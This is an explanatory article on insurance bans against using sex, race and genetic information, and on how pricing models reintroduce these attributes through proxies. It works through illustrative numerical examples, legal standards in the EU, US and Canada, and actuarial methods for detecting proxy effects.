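# Bans on insurers' use of sex, race and genetic information when models can infer them from other data

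## How insurers price risk and what an attribute ban forbids

Many laws forbid insurers to use certain facts about a person when they accept, refuse or price cover, even where those facts help to predict how much the person will claim. Such a law is an attribute ban, and the fact it names is the banned attribute. The best-known examples are sex, race and genetic test results. Permitted data is everything insurers may still lawfully use, such as age, address, type of car or claims history. Insurers now feed many items of permitted data into statistical models, and some of those items carry information about the banned attribute.

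### From expected claims to a premium

An insurance customer pays a premium, and the insurer pays out if a specified loss occurs. Insurers don't know which customers will have losses, but they can predict the total across a large group fairly well, so they work from averages. They estimate each customer's expected claims cost, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. A driver with a 5% chance of a £20,000 claim this year has an expected claims cost of £1,000, although the driver will most likely claim nothing.

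*The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera for the Association of British Insurers, describes how insurers price motor cover. Actuaries, who estimate insurance costs, fit a statistical model to past claims. They usually use a generalised linear model, which estimates how far each characteristic of the driver, the car and the policy raises or lowers the frequency and cost of claims. To get the technical price, they add overheads, the cost of capital and the cost of reinsurance (cover that the insurer itself buys) to the expected claims cost. Managers may then raise or lower the price in response to competitors, customer demand or the law.

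Underwriting is the decision about whom to cover and on what terms. It can matter more than the price. For example, a motor insurer may decline to cover a very young man with a high-performance car.

Insurers base both pricing and underwriting on risk classification, sorting customers into groups with similar expected claims. Each group's premiums reflect its own average claims, so members who claim less than average cover the losses of those who claim more. At the time of Oxera's study, British motor insurers typically classified customers by factors such as age, sex, marital status, occupation, driving record, vehicle, postcode and mileage. The effect of one factor can depend on another. In price quotes that Oxera collected in May 2010, young men paid far more than young women for the same cover on the same car, but the difference had disappeared by age 35.

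Insurers can use a characteristic to price risk if it correlates reliably with claims, even if it does not cause accidents. It helps if they can check the characteristic cheaply, which is one reason they liked sex as a rating factor. Under a draft revision of the American actuaries' professional standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, actuaries should have a rational explanation of the link between a characteristic and the risk, but they do not need to prove cause. Competition also encourages insurers to use predictive characteristics, because an insurer that ignores one risks losing the customers who cost the least to insure to a rival that uses it.

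Oxera gives a stylised example of what happens when the law bans insurers from pricing by a characteristic. A motor insurer charges £1,000 where the main driver is a young woman and £2,000 where the main driver is a young man. Of every 100 policies, women hold 40 and men 60, so the insurer collects £160,000. If it may no longer distinguish the two groups, it needs a single price of £1,600 to collect the same sum. Each woman then pays £600 more and each man £400 less, which shifts £24,000 in premiums from the men to the women.

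That calculation assumes that the same people keep buying insurance. An insurer that fears attracting more men than before may add a safety margin, and Oxera estimates that the premium could then be anywhere from £1,600 to £2,000. At £2,000, men would pay as much as before and women would pay twice as much. The transfer between the groups is arithmetic, but the margin is a forecast from a study commissioned by an industry that stood to lose a rating factor.

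### The kinds of prohibition

Attribute bans differ from the general fairness rule in much insurance law. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) explains that under the US state insurance regulators' model law, rates must not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". The law treats a price difference as unfair if it fails to reflect expected losses and expenses. By that test, charging young men more for motor cover is fair because they cost more to insure. An attribute ban applies even when the price difference is statistically justified, for reasons such as people's lack of control over the attribute or a history of prejudice.

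Bans vary considerably in what they forbid. Some concern only how the insurer gets the information. A law may forbid an insurer to require a genetic test but let it ask applicants about tests they have already taken. A stricter law also forbids the insurer to use existing results, sometimes only for policies below a certain size. Frees and Huang reproduce a 2017 comparison in which Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom restricted the use of existing results for policies below certain limits. Canada, France and several other countries restricted it altogether, and some of them also restricted the use of family history.

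An insurer may already know a customer's sex from an old application, or find a genetic test result in medical records it obtained for another purpose. A ban on asking for this information does not stop the insurer from using it, so many laws forbid use instead. Frees and Huang separate three points at which insurers treat people differently: when they issue, renew or cancel a policy, when they decide what it covers, and when they set the price. A ban on use may apply to only one of these.

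American state law shows the whole range. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014), in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, collected the statutes of the fifty states and Washington, D.C., as they stood in 2012, for nine characteristics and five lines of insurance. They placed each law on a six-step scale:

- the law expressly permits insurers to use the characteristic;
- the law is silent;
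- the law forbids "unfair discrimination" in general without naming the characteristic;
- the law limits its use when insurers issue, renew or cancel policies;
- the law forbids its use at one of those moments, or limits its use in pricing;
- the law forbids its use in pricing outright.

Arkansas forbade insurers to refuse a person "solely because of" race, among other traits, whereas Delaware forbade them to discriminate by race in any way. Avraham and colleagues read wording like Arkansas's as letting insurers use race where accurate actuarial data support it. They warn that insurers may find many limits short of an outright ban easy to satisfy, so what matters in practice is whether the ban is outright.

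An outright ban can require insurers either to leave the attribute out of their calculations or to ensure that it has no influence on the price by any route. The European Union's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women could be read as the second kind, since it provides that the use of sex as a factor "shall not result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits". But the guidelines on applying it allow factors that correlate with sex, provided they are "true risk factors in their own right". A man and a woman of the same age, with the same car, address and mileage, must therefore get the same quote, but average premiums for men and women may still differ because men and women do not, on average, drive the same cars or the same distances.

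An even stricter ban could stop insurers from recording the attribute at all. Oxera expected this version to have the most severe effects, because an insurer that does not know the mix of men and women among its policyholders cannot allow for it when setting a common price or its reserves.

### Why the line of insurance matters

Whether an insurer may use an attribute can depend on the type of insurance. US federal law bars insurers from using sex, medical history or genetic information to price individual health insurance, but it leaves most decisions about life, disability, motor and home insurance to the states. Avraham and colleagues found no state that banned the use of sex in all five lines of insurance they studied.

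Part of the explanation is whether people have to buy the insurance. The law in the United Kingdom requires drivers to insure against harm they do to others, and home insurance is often a practical condition of owning a home. The public tends to see a policy people cannot do without as a necessity, and lawmakers are readier to control its price. Compulsion also makes a ban easier to sustain, since customers who dislike the common price cannot simply go without insurance.

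Avraham and colleagues give three reasons to expect weaker restrictions on life insurers. Few people have to buy life insurance, a person who expects to die early can buy several policies that each pay in full, and policyholders can sell their policies to investors. Disability cover and long-term care cover, which pays for help with daily living in old age or illness, fall somewhere between life and health insurance.

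A single policy can combine compulsory and voluntary cover. British law requires drivers to insure only their liability to third parties, so they can choose whether to insure their own car against damage. Some people can also put off buying a car. A ban in a compulsory line can therefore still change what people buy, though by less than in a voluntary line.

### Sex, race and genetic information

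The European Union has the broadest ban on insurers' use of sex. Its 2004 directive let member states exempt insurers who could justify using sex with statistics, but the European Court of Justice ended that exemption in a 2011 ruling that covers every line of insurance. American rules vary by state, and Frees and Huang listed only six states that barred insurers from using sex to price motor insurance.

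No US federal statute directly bans race discrimination in motor insurance (Wriggins 2022), and Avraham and colleagues found that 23 jurisdictions had no ban of their own on it in 2012. Insurers now rarely, if ever, use race openly, so most of the current dispute is about facially neutral data such as credit scores and postcodes.

Genetic bans are newer, and they differ in what they count as genetic information. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers family medical history and the use of genetic services as well as test results, so a health insurer cannot use a parent's illness in place of a test. The act does not extend to life, long-term care or disability insurance, but Anderson, Lewis and Prince surveyed all fifty states and found that several regulate the use of genetic information in those lines. In 2020, for example, Florida barred life and long-term care insurers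 from using genetic information to refuse cover or set prices.

### Adverse selection and community rating

Insurers' standard objection to all these bans is adverse selection. When prices do not reflect risk, people who know they are high-risk tend to buy more cover, and low-risk people buy less. If customers of the motor insurer that charges everyone £1,600 were free to leave and half of the 40 women did so, the remaining 20 women and 60 men would cost £140,000, or £1,750 each. The higher price would give the other women a stronger reason to leave. Once they had all gone, the men would pay their full cost of £2,000 and the women would have no cover. Economists call the extreme case a death spiral. It requires that customers know their own risk, act on it and have a real choice about buying, and those conditions are often not met. Oxera itself thought large effects of this kind unlikely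 in compulsory motor insurance.

Community rating, a rule that everyone, or everyone in a broad class, pays the same premium, is the furthest-reaching alternative to classification. An attribute ban allows insurers to use any factor it doesn't list, whereas pure community rating allows none and milder forms allow only a few. In US individual health insurance, which has a mild form, only age, location, tobacco use, plan category and the inclusion of family members may affect the price, according to the federal government's page *How insurance companies set health premiums*. Older customers may pay up to three times as much as younger ones, and tobacco users up to 50% more. An insurer under such a rule cannot use a customer's shopping records to set premiums, however well they predict illness. Adverse selection is also a greater worry than under a ban on one attribute, because the insurer gives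 up far more information.

Attribute bans let insurers keep using most of their data, and Oxera illustrates the problem this creates with an artificial example. In it, women cost £1,000 to insure and men £1,500, whatever the colour of their car, but men drive 80% of the red cars and women 80% of the blue ones. An insurer that may use colour but not sex will find that red cars cost £1,400 on average and blue cars £1,100, and will charge those amounts. If there are equal numbers of each colour, the average man then pays £1,340 and the average woman £1,160, so £180 of the original £500 gap remains even though the insurer no longer uses sex. A woman with a red car pays £400 more than women cost to insure.

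A regulator could ban the use of car colour, because in this example it has no bearing on accidents. Engine size is harder to deal with because it correlates with sex but also predicts claims among men and among women separately. Modern pricing models use many such variables and can combine them. If a model can infer the banned attribute from the remaining data, does deleting that attribute still protect anyone?

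## What attribute bans are meant to protect

The purpose of a ban determines whether deleting an attribute from a pricing model protects anyone. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, distinguish four purposes of laws against using facts that predict costs: sharing risk across society, making sure people aren't deterred from valuable activities such as genetic testing, limiting or reversing the effects of past discrimination, and preventing stereotyping. Genetic laws often also aim to protect privacy.

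An imaginary insurer helps to tell these purposes apart. It sells life insurance to 1,000 people of the same age, 200 of whom carry a gene variant that shortens life. Expected claims are £1,000 a year for each carrier and £200 for each of the others. The law forbids the insurer to ask about the variant, require a test or use a test result. If it could not identify the carriers, it would have to charge everyone £360. But it has a model that identifies them without error from shopping records, phone locations and web browsing. It therefore charges carriers £1,000 and everyone else £200, as it would without the ban, though it has never asked anyone about their genes.

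Prince and Schwarcz think it does not matter whether an insurer's staff bear ill will toward carriers of a genetic variant or know what the model has detected. When an attribute predicts costs and the insurer has no more direct measure of the risk, using it is a sensible business decision. A legislature that bans it anyway must be worried about what happens to people who have the attribute, and the same things can happen to them whether the insurer asks about the attribute or infers it.

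### Sharing risk

A ban meant to share risk succeeds if people with the attribute can buy adequate, affordable cover and everyone else pays part of the cost. Health insurance is the clearest case. Prince and Schwarcz note that people with serious existing conditions typically cannot get such cover in unregulated markets.

All insurance involves at least what Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, call chance solidarity, in which people who face similar risks agree to share the losses of whoever turns out to be unlucky. Under risk solidarity, low-risk people also subsidise high-risk people. The imaginary insurer preserves chance solidarity, since carriers still insure one another against an early death. But it charges carriers £1,000 instead of £360, which abolishes risk solidarity, so the ban has failed completely by that measure.

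Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026), in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, expect a milder version of this in life and disability insurance. Bans on using genetic test results for smaller policies spread the cost of inherited disease. Newer predictions, which combine genes with brain scans, blood markers and clinical assessments, let insurers sort people more finely. It is unclear whether a law about "genetic" information covers these predictions.

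### Keeping people willing to take tests

Congress passed the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act largely because people were avoiding genetic tests for fear of how insurers and employers would use the results. State laws that stop insurers from penalising victims of domestic violence have a similar purpose, since a victim who expects a higher premium may not go to a doctor or the police. These bans succeed if people get tested, seek help and join research as freely as they would if insurers had no use for the information.

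If inference is perfect, the imaginary insurer charges a carrier £1,000 whether or not she has taken a test, so avoiding the test saves her nothing. The deterrent returns if the model relies on evidence of the activity itself. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. People at risk would then have a reason to avoid the group, and perhaps the clinic. Whether inference defeats this purpose therefore depends on which data the model uses as well as its accuracy.

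It also depends on what people believe. Prince and Schwarcz point out that customers who cannot see how a model works may not know what to avoid, or may avoid far more than necessary. After life insurers began to use social media, the *Wall Street Journal* advised readers to post pictures of themselves exercising and leave out any of them smoking.

### Past discrimination

By this standard, a ban on using race succeeds if it weakens the link between past mistreatment and present disadvantage. A group's higher expected claims may result from that mistreatment, so an accurate price can pass on its effects. Prince and Schwarcz describe a loop in which past discrimination makes it harder to find steady work, a patchy work history limits access to credit, and poor credit makes insurance harder to get. Schwarcz (2020), in *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, adds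 that people need motor and home insurance to get ahead, so higher premiums make it harder to escape poverty.

If the imaginary insurer inferred race instead of a gene variant, the loop would continue. It might be harder to challenge, because the prices would come from data that look neutral. According to Schwarcz, courts and regulators read state bans narrowly, but they do apply them to insurers that deliberately create a stand-in for race. The bans would not cover an insurer that had only trained its model to predict claims.

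### Stereotyping

In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles pension scheme that took larger contributions from women than from men for the same monthly benefit, because women live longer on average. The court held that this broke employment discrimination law because it treated each woman as if she would live as long as the average woman. The court reasoned the same way in *Norris* (1983), quoted in Avraham's *Discrimination and insurance* (2018): "[e]ven a true generalization about [a] class cannot justify class-based treatment". Chief Justice Burger dissented in *Manhart*, arguing that because nobody can know how long one person will live, using the figures for each sex treats people as individually as possible.

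A ban with this purpose succeeds if people who are unlike the rest of their group are not charged for the group's average risk. The imaginary insurer fails this test, even though its model always identifies correctly who carries the variant. The model cannot predict which carriers will die at 45 and which will live to 90, so the insurer charges them all £1,000. Better data can also reduce stereotyping, as Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge. A motor insurer that measures how a young man drives no longer needs to assume that he drives like other young men. Inferring group membership defeats the ban's purpose, but measuring a person's own risk can serve it.

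### Privacy

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract or service. It also forbids using a person's results without written consent. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld these provisions five to four in *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020). Three of the five judges in the majority said the law's main aim was to protect people's control over the detailed personal information that genetic tests reveal. One of them, Justice Karakatsanis, wrote of a "privacy interest in not finding out" what one's genes reveal, as quoted by the law firm Hicks Morley.

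Rensink and colleagues point out that people might feel pushed into a genetic test they did not want if a good result brought a lower premium, even if no one required them to take it.

A ban with this aim succeeds if nobody has to take a test, hand over a result or learn something they would rather not know. The imaginary insurer meets the first two conditions but can still break the third, because an untested applicant who is quoted £1,000 can infer that she is probably a carrier. She has also lost control of the information, since a company knows something about her body that she never disclosed. The Canadian act defines a genetic test as one that analyses DNA, RNA or chromosomes, so a guess based on shopping records appears to fall outside it.

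### Do unchanged prices mean no protection?

It is tempting to argue that if prices still track the attribute, the ban protects nobody. The argument has three premises:

1. Insurers' prices still track the banned attribute, because permitted data reveal it.
2. If prices still track the attribute, people who have it pay what they would have paid without the ban.
3. A ban can help people only by changing what they pay.

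The conclusion follows if all three are true. The first two are true of the imaginary insurer, so in that case the conclusion depends on the third.

People benefit from a ban that stops insurers from forcing them to give blood samples, whatever premiums they pay. This protection matters a great deal for genetic information but very little for sex, which insurers could learn without a medical procedure.

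A ban can also reassure people who would otherwise avoid genetic tests, but that reassurance may be false. A woman with a family history of cancer may trust the ban, take a test she would otherwise have refused, and learn of her risk early enough for treatment to help. Her health benefits even if insurers later infer the result. But if they infer it from her visits to the clinic, she was wrong about how the test could affect her insurance when she decided to take it, and a government that encouraged her belief has misled her. The reassurance also may not last beyond the first news reports about how insurers set their prices. People make the opposite mistake too. Rensink and colleagues report that many people at genetic risk in the Netherlands fear that a bad result could prevent them from getting a mortgage, even though this may not be so.

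Some philosophers would reject the third premise for another reason. Avraham summarises Deborah Hellman's view that direct discrimination is wrong because it demeans people by treating them as morally inferior. On that view, a law that stops insurers from openly pricing by race achieves something even if no premium changes. That benefit is real, but small for a customer whose premium stays the same. Prince and Schwarcz also doubt that objections to the act of classifying can explain bans on attributes that predict costs.

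The second premise is false for most real insurers. They rely on proxies, which are permitted data that predict claims at least partly because they carry information about the banned attribute. Schwarcz notes that a proxy only partly reproduces the effect of using the attribute, and that the extent depends on how good the proxy is.

### The average member and the individual

Suppose the insurer's model flags 200 of the 1,000 customers as likely carriers, but only 100 of them are, and it misses another 100 carriers. The flagged customers cost an average of £600 each and the rest £300, so the insurer charges the two groups those prices.

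| Customers | Number | Expected claims and price without a ban | Price with a ban and no inference | Price with a ban and a poor proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, flagged | 100 | £1,000 | £360 | £600 |
| Carriers, missed | 100 | £1,000 | £360 | £300 |
| Non-carriers, flagged | 100 | £200 | £360 | £600 |
| Non-carriers, not flagged | 700 | £200 | £360 | £300 |

The average carrier now pays £450 and the average non-carrier £337.50. Prices still correlate with the variant, but the ban has cut the gap between these averages by 86%, from £800 to £112.50, which is a considerable success by that measure.

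The 100 non-carriers whom the model flagged pay three times what they cost to insure, and £400 more than they would have paid without any ban. If the law forbids insurers to use test results of any kind, these customers cannot correct the mistake with a negative result. The carriers whom the model missed pay less than they would if the insurer could infer nothing.

Group averages are a reasonable way to judge whether a ban spreads risk or undoes past discrimination, because both purposes concern how a group fares. They are a poor way to judge whether it prevents stereotyping or protects privacy, which depend on what happens to each person. A ban can therefore protect carriers of a genetic variant as a group and still expose some people to a new kind of mistake.

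A ban can leave the average member of the protected group worse off. Avraham cites findings that women's life insurance premiums rose after the European Union required unisex prices. Avraham therefore proposes asking first whether the insurer's practice is wrong in itself, and then whether a ban would harm the protected group or others so much that it would be unjust overall.

### The case for accurate prices

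All of this assumes that high-risk people have some claim to cheaper cover. Many insurers and economists disagree. They favour actuarial fairness, which Landes (2015) describes in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?* as the principle that each person's premium should match that person's expected losses as closely as possible. By this standard, the imaginary insurer's pricing is fair and the ban it evades is unfair. Baumann and Loi explain the appeal of this principle as that of an equal exchange, in which the customer's premium equals the expected loss the insurer takes on.

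The strongest argument for accurate prices is that they divide the gains from insurance more equally. *Premium Justice*, an article in the *University of Chicago Business Law Review*, compares two customers. Charles has a genetic disease and expects $5,000 of medical costs this year, while David expects $3,500. Each dislikes uncertainty enough to pay 25% more than his expected costs for full cover, so Charles would pay up to $6,250 and David up to $4,375. If both pay the average expected cost of $4,250, Charles gets cover for $2,000 less than it is worth to him, and David for only $125 less. If each pays his own expected costs, Charles gains $1,250 and David gains $875. The total gain is $2,125 either way, but accurate prices divide it more evenly, and neither man has a better claim to it because the pool needs both.

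The argument works only if people at higher risk are willing to pay more for cover and a dollar is worth as much to Charles as to David. An exactly equal split would give each man $1,062.50, but the insurer would have to charge Charles $5,187.50, which is more than he costs, and David $3,312.50. Few people would call that fair to Charles, who gains more from insurance only because he has a worse problem to insure. This suggests that equal benefit from the policy is not what matters most.

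*Premium Justice* accepts that society may owe Charles something for his bad luck, but holds that insurance regulation is the wrong way to provide it. That is persuasive where taxes and public services compensate people like Charles, but elsewhere accurate pricing leaves him $1,500 a year worse off than David for an illness he did not choose. The case for a ban is also stronger when people cannot do without the insurance. Daniels (1990), in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, made a related objection to health insurers who said that including people at high risk of HIV was unfair to low-risk customers. He argued that the insurers treated it as obvious that social fairness requires actuarial fairness, when that was the point in dispute.

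A person's accurate price is also hard to define. Insurers can observe only the average claims of a class, and everyone belongs to many classes. Baumann and Loi explain that a client's estimated risk as a person of a certain age differs from his estimated risk as a man. A price that ignores the gene variant is therefore still accurate for the broader class that includes both carriers and non-carriers. Baumann and Loi nevertheless defend risk-based pricing for private insurers, and propose that people who pay the same premium should have the same average claims whichever group they belong to. A fully successful ban breaks that rule by design, since everyone pays £360 while carriers' claims average £1,000 and non-carriers' claims average £200.

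Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024) offer another account of fairness in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*. They argue that the fair price is the one the parties agree on when both are equally uncertain about the insured event. By that standard, the imaginary insurer's prices are unfair to an untested customer, even if they are accurate, because the insurer knows whether she carries the variant and she does not. A customer who has taken a test also violates the standard if she hides the result from an insurer that cannot infer it.

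## What separates a proxy from an ordinary risk factor

A ban that covers inferred information works only if someone can tell which permitted data stand in for the banned attribute. Correlation alone is too broad a test, because mileage and type of car both correlate with sex, and banning every factor that does would leave a motor insurer with very little to base prices on. Prince and Schwarcz instead consider why a factor is useful to the insurer.

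### Disparate impact, proxy discrimination and intent

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice leaves one protected group worse off on average, whatever the reason. Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a narrower form of disparate impact, in which the practice is useful to the insurer at least partly because it disadvantages that group.

Their example of the life insurer that charges members of a Facebook group more shows the difference. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants. Its members are more likely to have relatives with BRCA-related cancers, which is presumably why the insurer's model picked out the group. The insurer is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic information. The higher price probably also falls more heavily on African Americans, but race isn't why membership predicts claims. The practice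 therefore has a disparate impact by race but isn't proxy discrimination by race.

An insurer can test statistically whether a factor is a proxy by adding the banned attribute to its model, so that the model compares only people with the same value of that attribute, and checking whether the factor still predicts claims. Membership of the Facebook group would probably predict nothing among people with the same BRCA genes, but it would predict claims as well as before among people of the same race. Car colour in the earlier example is a proxy for sex in the same way that membership is for genes, because red cars cost the insurer no more than blue ones when it compares men with men.

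The conclusion about race depends on Prince and Schwarcz's explicit assumption that variables like income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. If the insurer's model lacked data on those variables, race would help predict early death, and membership could become a partial proxy for race as well. Whether a factor is a proxy therefore depends on the attribute in question and on what other data the model has.

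An insurer intentionally discriminates by proxy if it chooses a factor because that factor tracks a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz cite an employment case, *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which a company fired a man whose pension rights were about to become permanent. The US Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, since length of service differs from age even though the two correlate. It would have been age discrimination if the company had targeted people close to a pension because it assumed they were old.

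An insurer that trains a model to predict claims usually doesn't choose factors because they track sex, race or genetic information, and it may not know which ones do. A customer would then have to complain of disparate impact. US federal law recognises such complaints in employment and housing, but state insurance law generally does not.

### Causal, opaque and indirect proxies

Prince and Schwarcz also sort proxies by why the banned attribute predicts the outcome in the first place.

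In causal proxy discrimination, the attribute itself causes the loss. An example is the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. People whose HTT gene contains more than a certain number of repeats almost always develop the disease, people below the threshold never do, and no other information improves the prediction. A model without the test result can still use proxies such as visits to a support group's website or family history, since a person with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. However much permitted data the insurer collects, knowing about the gene would always help it predict losses.

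Opaque proxy discrimination arises when a protected attribute predicts claims through something that nobody can yet measure or fully understand. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but care is difficult to measure, so knowing a driver's sex improves predictions even when the insurer has other data. Telematics devices make care easier to measure by recording how people drive. An insurer that knows how often a driver brakes hard gains less from knowing the driver's sex.

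Indirect proxy discrimination occurs when a protected attribute stands in for something measurable that is missing from the model. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an employer that needs tall workers but has no data on applicants' heights. Its model might use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer their sex, and so roughly how tall they are. The employer could stop this by giving the model the applicants' heights.

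More data therefore makes a stand-in for the Huntington's gene more accurate, but it makes a stand-in for height unnecessary. The link between sex and life expectancy involves all three types. Hormones may directly affect how long people live, the possible benefits of being a caregiver are hard to measure, and differences in smoking are easy to measure if the insurer asks. A life insurer that asked about smoking would remove only part of its reason to infer sex. Prince and Schwarcz accept that it may be impossible to work out in advance how much proxy discrimination a particular model will produce.

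### The European standard of a true risk factor

Under European law, the distinction depends on whether the insurer can justify using the factor. Under the 2004 directive on equal treatment, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral factor puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the insurer has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) apply this to pricing by allowing factors that correlate with sex only if they are "true risk factors in their own right".

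The Commission illustrates the standard with one permitted factor and one prohibited factor. Motor insurers may charge more for larger engines, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they may not base premiums on the driver's size or weight. The guidelines include no statistical method for deciding other cases.

The ban on using sex rested on an objection to proxies. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the European Court of Justice in the case that ended insurers' exemption, argued that life expectancy depends heavily on people's habits and on economic and social conditions. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes her as objecting to the use of sex as "a kind of substitute criterion for other distinguishing features". On that view, an insurer that inferred sex from body size would be using one proxy to estimate another.

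### Hard cases

Suppose women cost £900 a year to insure in a car with a small engine and £1,100 in one with a large engine, while men cost £1,300 and £1,500. A large engine adds £200 for either sex, so engine size still predicts claims when the insurer controls for sex, and it looks like a true risk factor.

But suppose also that men drive 80% of the cars with large engines and women 80% of those with small ones. An insurer that may not use sex will find that large engines cost £1,420 on average and small ones £980. The engine itself accounts for £200 of that £440 difference, and the driver's sex accounts for the other £240. This is proxy discrimination by Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because engine size is useful to the insurer partly as an indicator of sex. The Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use engine size and set no limit on how much they may charge for it.

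Pinsent Masons gives shoe size as an example of a direct proxy for sex that insurers could not lawfully use. It presumably fails both the Commission's test and Prince and Schwarcz's, since there is no obvious reason why men with large feet should have more accidents than men with small feet. A driver's weight would pass Prince and Schwarcz's test if heavier drivers had more accidents than lighter drivers of the same sex, but the Commission rules it out.

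Pinsent Masons also imagines that builders have more crashes than other people and pay more for motor insurance. Since most builders are men, the firm warns that the higher price could be indirect discrimination. An insurer could apply Prince and Schwarcz's test by comparing male builders with other men, and female builders with other women. If builders crash no more often than others of their own sex, occupation is only a proxy for sex.

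If builders crash more often, the reason may be that they drive further. Occupation would then be a proxy for mileage, which insurers are allowed to use, and not for sex. But it is doubtful that occupation is a risk factor "in its own right". A court might also decide that charging by occupation is unnecessary when the insurer can ask about mileage.

**The BRCA Facebook group.** The Commission's guidelines concern only sex, but they can be applied here by analogy. Joining a Facebook group doesn't shorten anyone's life, so on a strict reading membership is not a true risk factor. Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, membership is a proxy for genes and not for race. In a country that banned insurers from using race but let them use genetic information, the European standard would therefore stop an insurer from using the group, while Prince and Schwarcz's test would not.

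### Factors that are both proxies and causes

It is common for a factor, like engine size, to be both a proxy and a cause. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, give the example of smoking, which can correlate with sex and has a well-established link to health. An insurer that dropped every such factor would lose much of its legitimate information. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, therefore prefer the term "proxy effects" to "proxies". They focus on how a model uses a variable, and even a valid risk factor can have a proxy effect.

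*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), describes the problem as a form of omitted variable bias. When a model lacks a variable that matters, it attributes that variable's effect to the variables that correlate with it. In the example above, the model attributes £240 of the difference between men and women to their engines.

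*What is fair?* defines this idea exactly. Take two groups of customers, or portfolios, that differ only in how the banned attribute relates to the permitted data. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if a customer with the same permitted data would pay the same price in both. Deleting sex from the engine example fails this test, because the charge for a large engine would change with the mix of drivers even if the engines were no more or less dangerous. If men drove half of the cars of each type, the extra charge would fall from £440 to £200. If women drove 80% of the cars with large engines, those cars would become £40 cheaper to insure than the others.

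Lindholm and colleagues show that deleting the attribute leads to proxy discrimination that matters only if two conditions hold. The permitted data must help predict the attribute, and the attribute must still affect expected claims among people with the same permitted data. If telematics data captured everything that sex could reveal about accidents, the second condition would fail, and the price would not depend on how accurately an insurer could infer sex from someone's driving.

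Their definition, unlike Prince and Schwarcz's, does not require harm to any group. Proxying can hide a difference between groups. Suppose young men cost £100 to insure, young women £200, older men £300 and older women £400. Half the customers are older, and men make up 80% of the older customers and 20% of the younger ones. An insurer that deletes sex from its data charges older customers £320 and younger ones £180, so the average man pays £84 more than the average woman.

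That price for older customers is low because most of them are men, who cost less than women of the same age. If the insurer removes this effect by giving the two sexes equal weight at every age, it charges older customers £350 and younger ones £150. The average man then pays £120 more than the average woman. A regulator who compared only the average premiums of men and women would conclude that removing the proxying had made things worse. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that common definitions of indirect discrimination may conflate proxying with an adverse effect on the group, since they appear to require both.

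Côté and colleagues estimated how large proxy effects can be, using data on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017 and treating the driver's credit score as if the law had banned it. They compared the prices an insurer would set by deleting the score with those it would set by controlling for it. Most customers would have paid slightly less under simple deletion, but a minority would have paid roughly 15% to 30% too much, which an average across all customers would have hidden.

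### Testing without the banned attribute

An insurer can't control for an attribute it has no data on. *What is fair?* builds on *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers. The earlier paper concludes that to avoid proxy discrimination, insurers generally have to collect the information they are banned from using to set prices, and that collecting it may conflict with customers' privacy.

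How hard the test is to run depends on the attribute. The European Commission lets insurers collect and store data on sex for purposes such as calculating reserves, so a European insurer could run the test for sex. An insurer that has never recorded its customers' race could not run it for race. Under Canada's genetic law, an insurer would have to rely on genetic test results that customers had agreed in writing to let it use, and many people have never taken a genetic test.

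Crude data can also make a proxy look like an ordinary risk factor. Suppose an insurer records only whether a person has any BRCA variant, although some variants are more dangerous than others. If members of the Facebook group tended to have the more dangerous ones, membership would still predict claims after the insurer controlled for its yes-or-no record, and would wrongly appear to do so independently of genes. Hardy, Araiza Iturria and Marriott (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, warn more generally that measurement error can create spurious correlations between the attribute and claims.

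### What causal accounts would keep

Proxy discrimination has no single accepted definition. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed earlier work and found definitions based on statistical dependence, on causes and on intentions. The causal definitions matter most for the European standard, because whether something is a true risk factor seems to be a question about causes.

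Causal accounts begin with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an example from Côté and colleagues, the model of a car directly affects the cost of claims, while credit history only correlates with that cost because income influences both. An attribute that influences both a permitted factor and claims is a confounder, which makes the factor look more or less important than it is. In *Causal Inference and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Côté compares fair insurers, who try to remove bias from prohibited confounders, to causal researchers, who try to remove bias from irrelevant ones. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025) use a causal diagram in *A fair price to pay* to define direct and indirect discrimination formally.

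These researchers still disagree about which factors an insurer may keep. Côté and colleagues hold that a causal price should include only permitted factors that cause claims, each affecting the premium only as much as it affects the risk. In their example, this would exclude credit history even if it were unrelated to the banned attribute.

Hardy and colleagues also separate causal risk factors from other rating factors, but their advice depends on the protected attribute's role. If the attribute is a confounder, they generally prefer to average its effect out of the price. If it has no direct effect on claims, deleting it should in principle give the same result as averaging, and they generally prefer deletion because data errors could distort the averaging.

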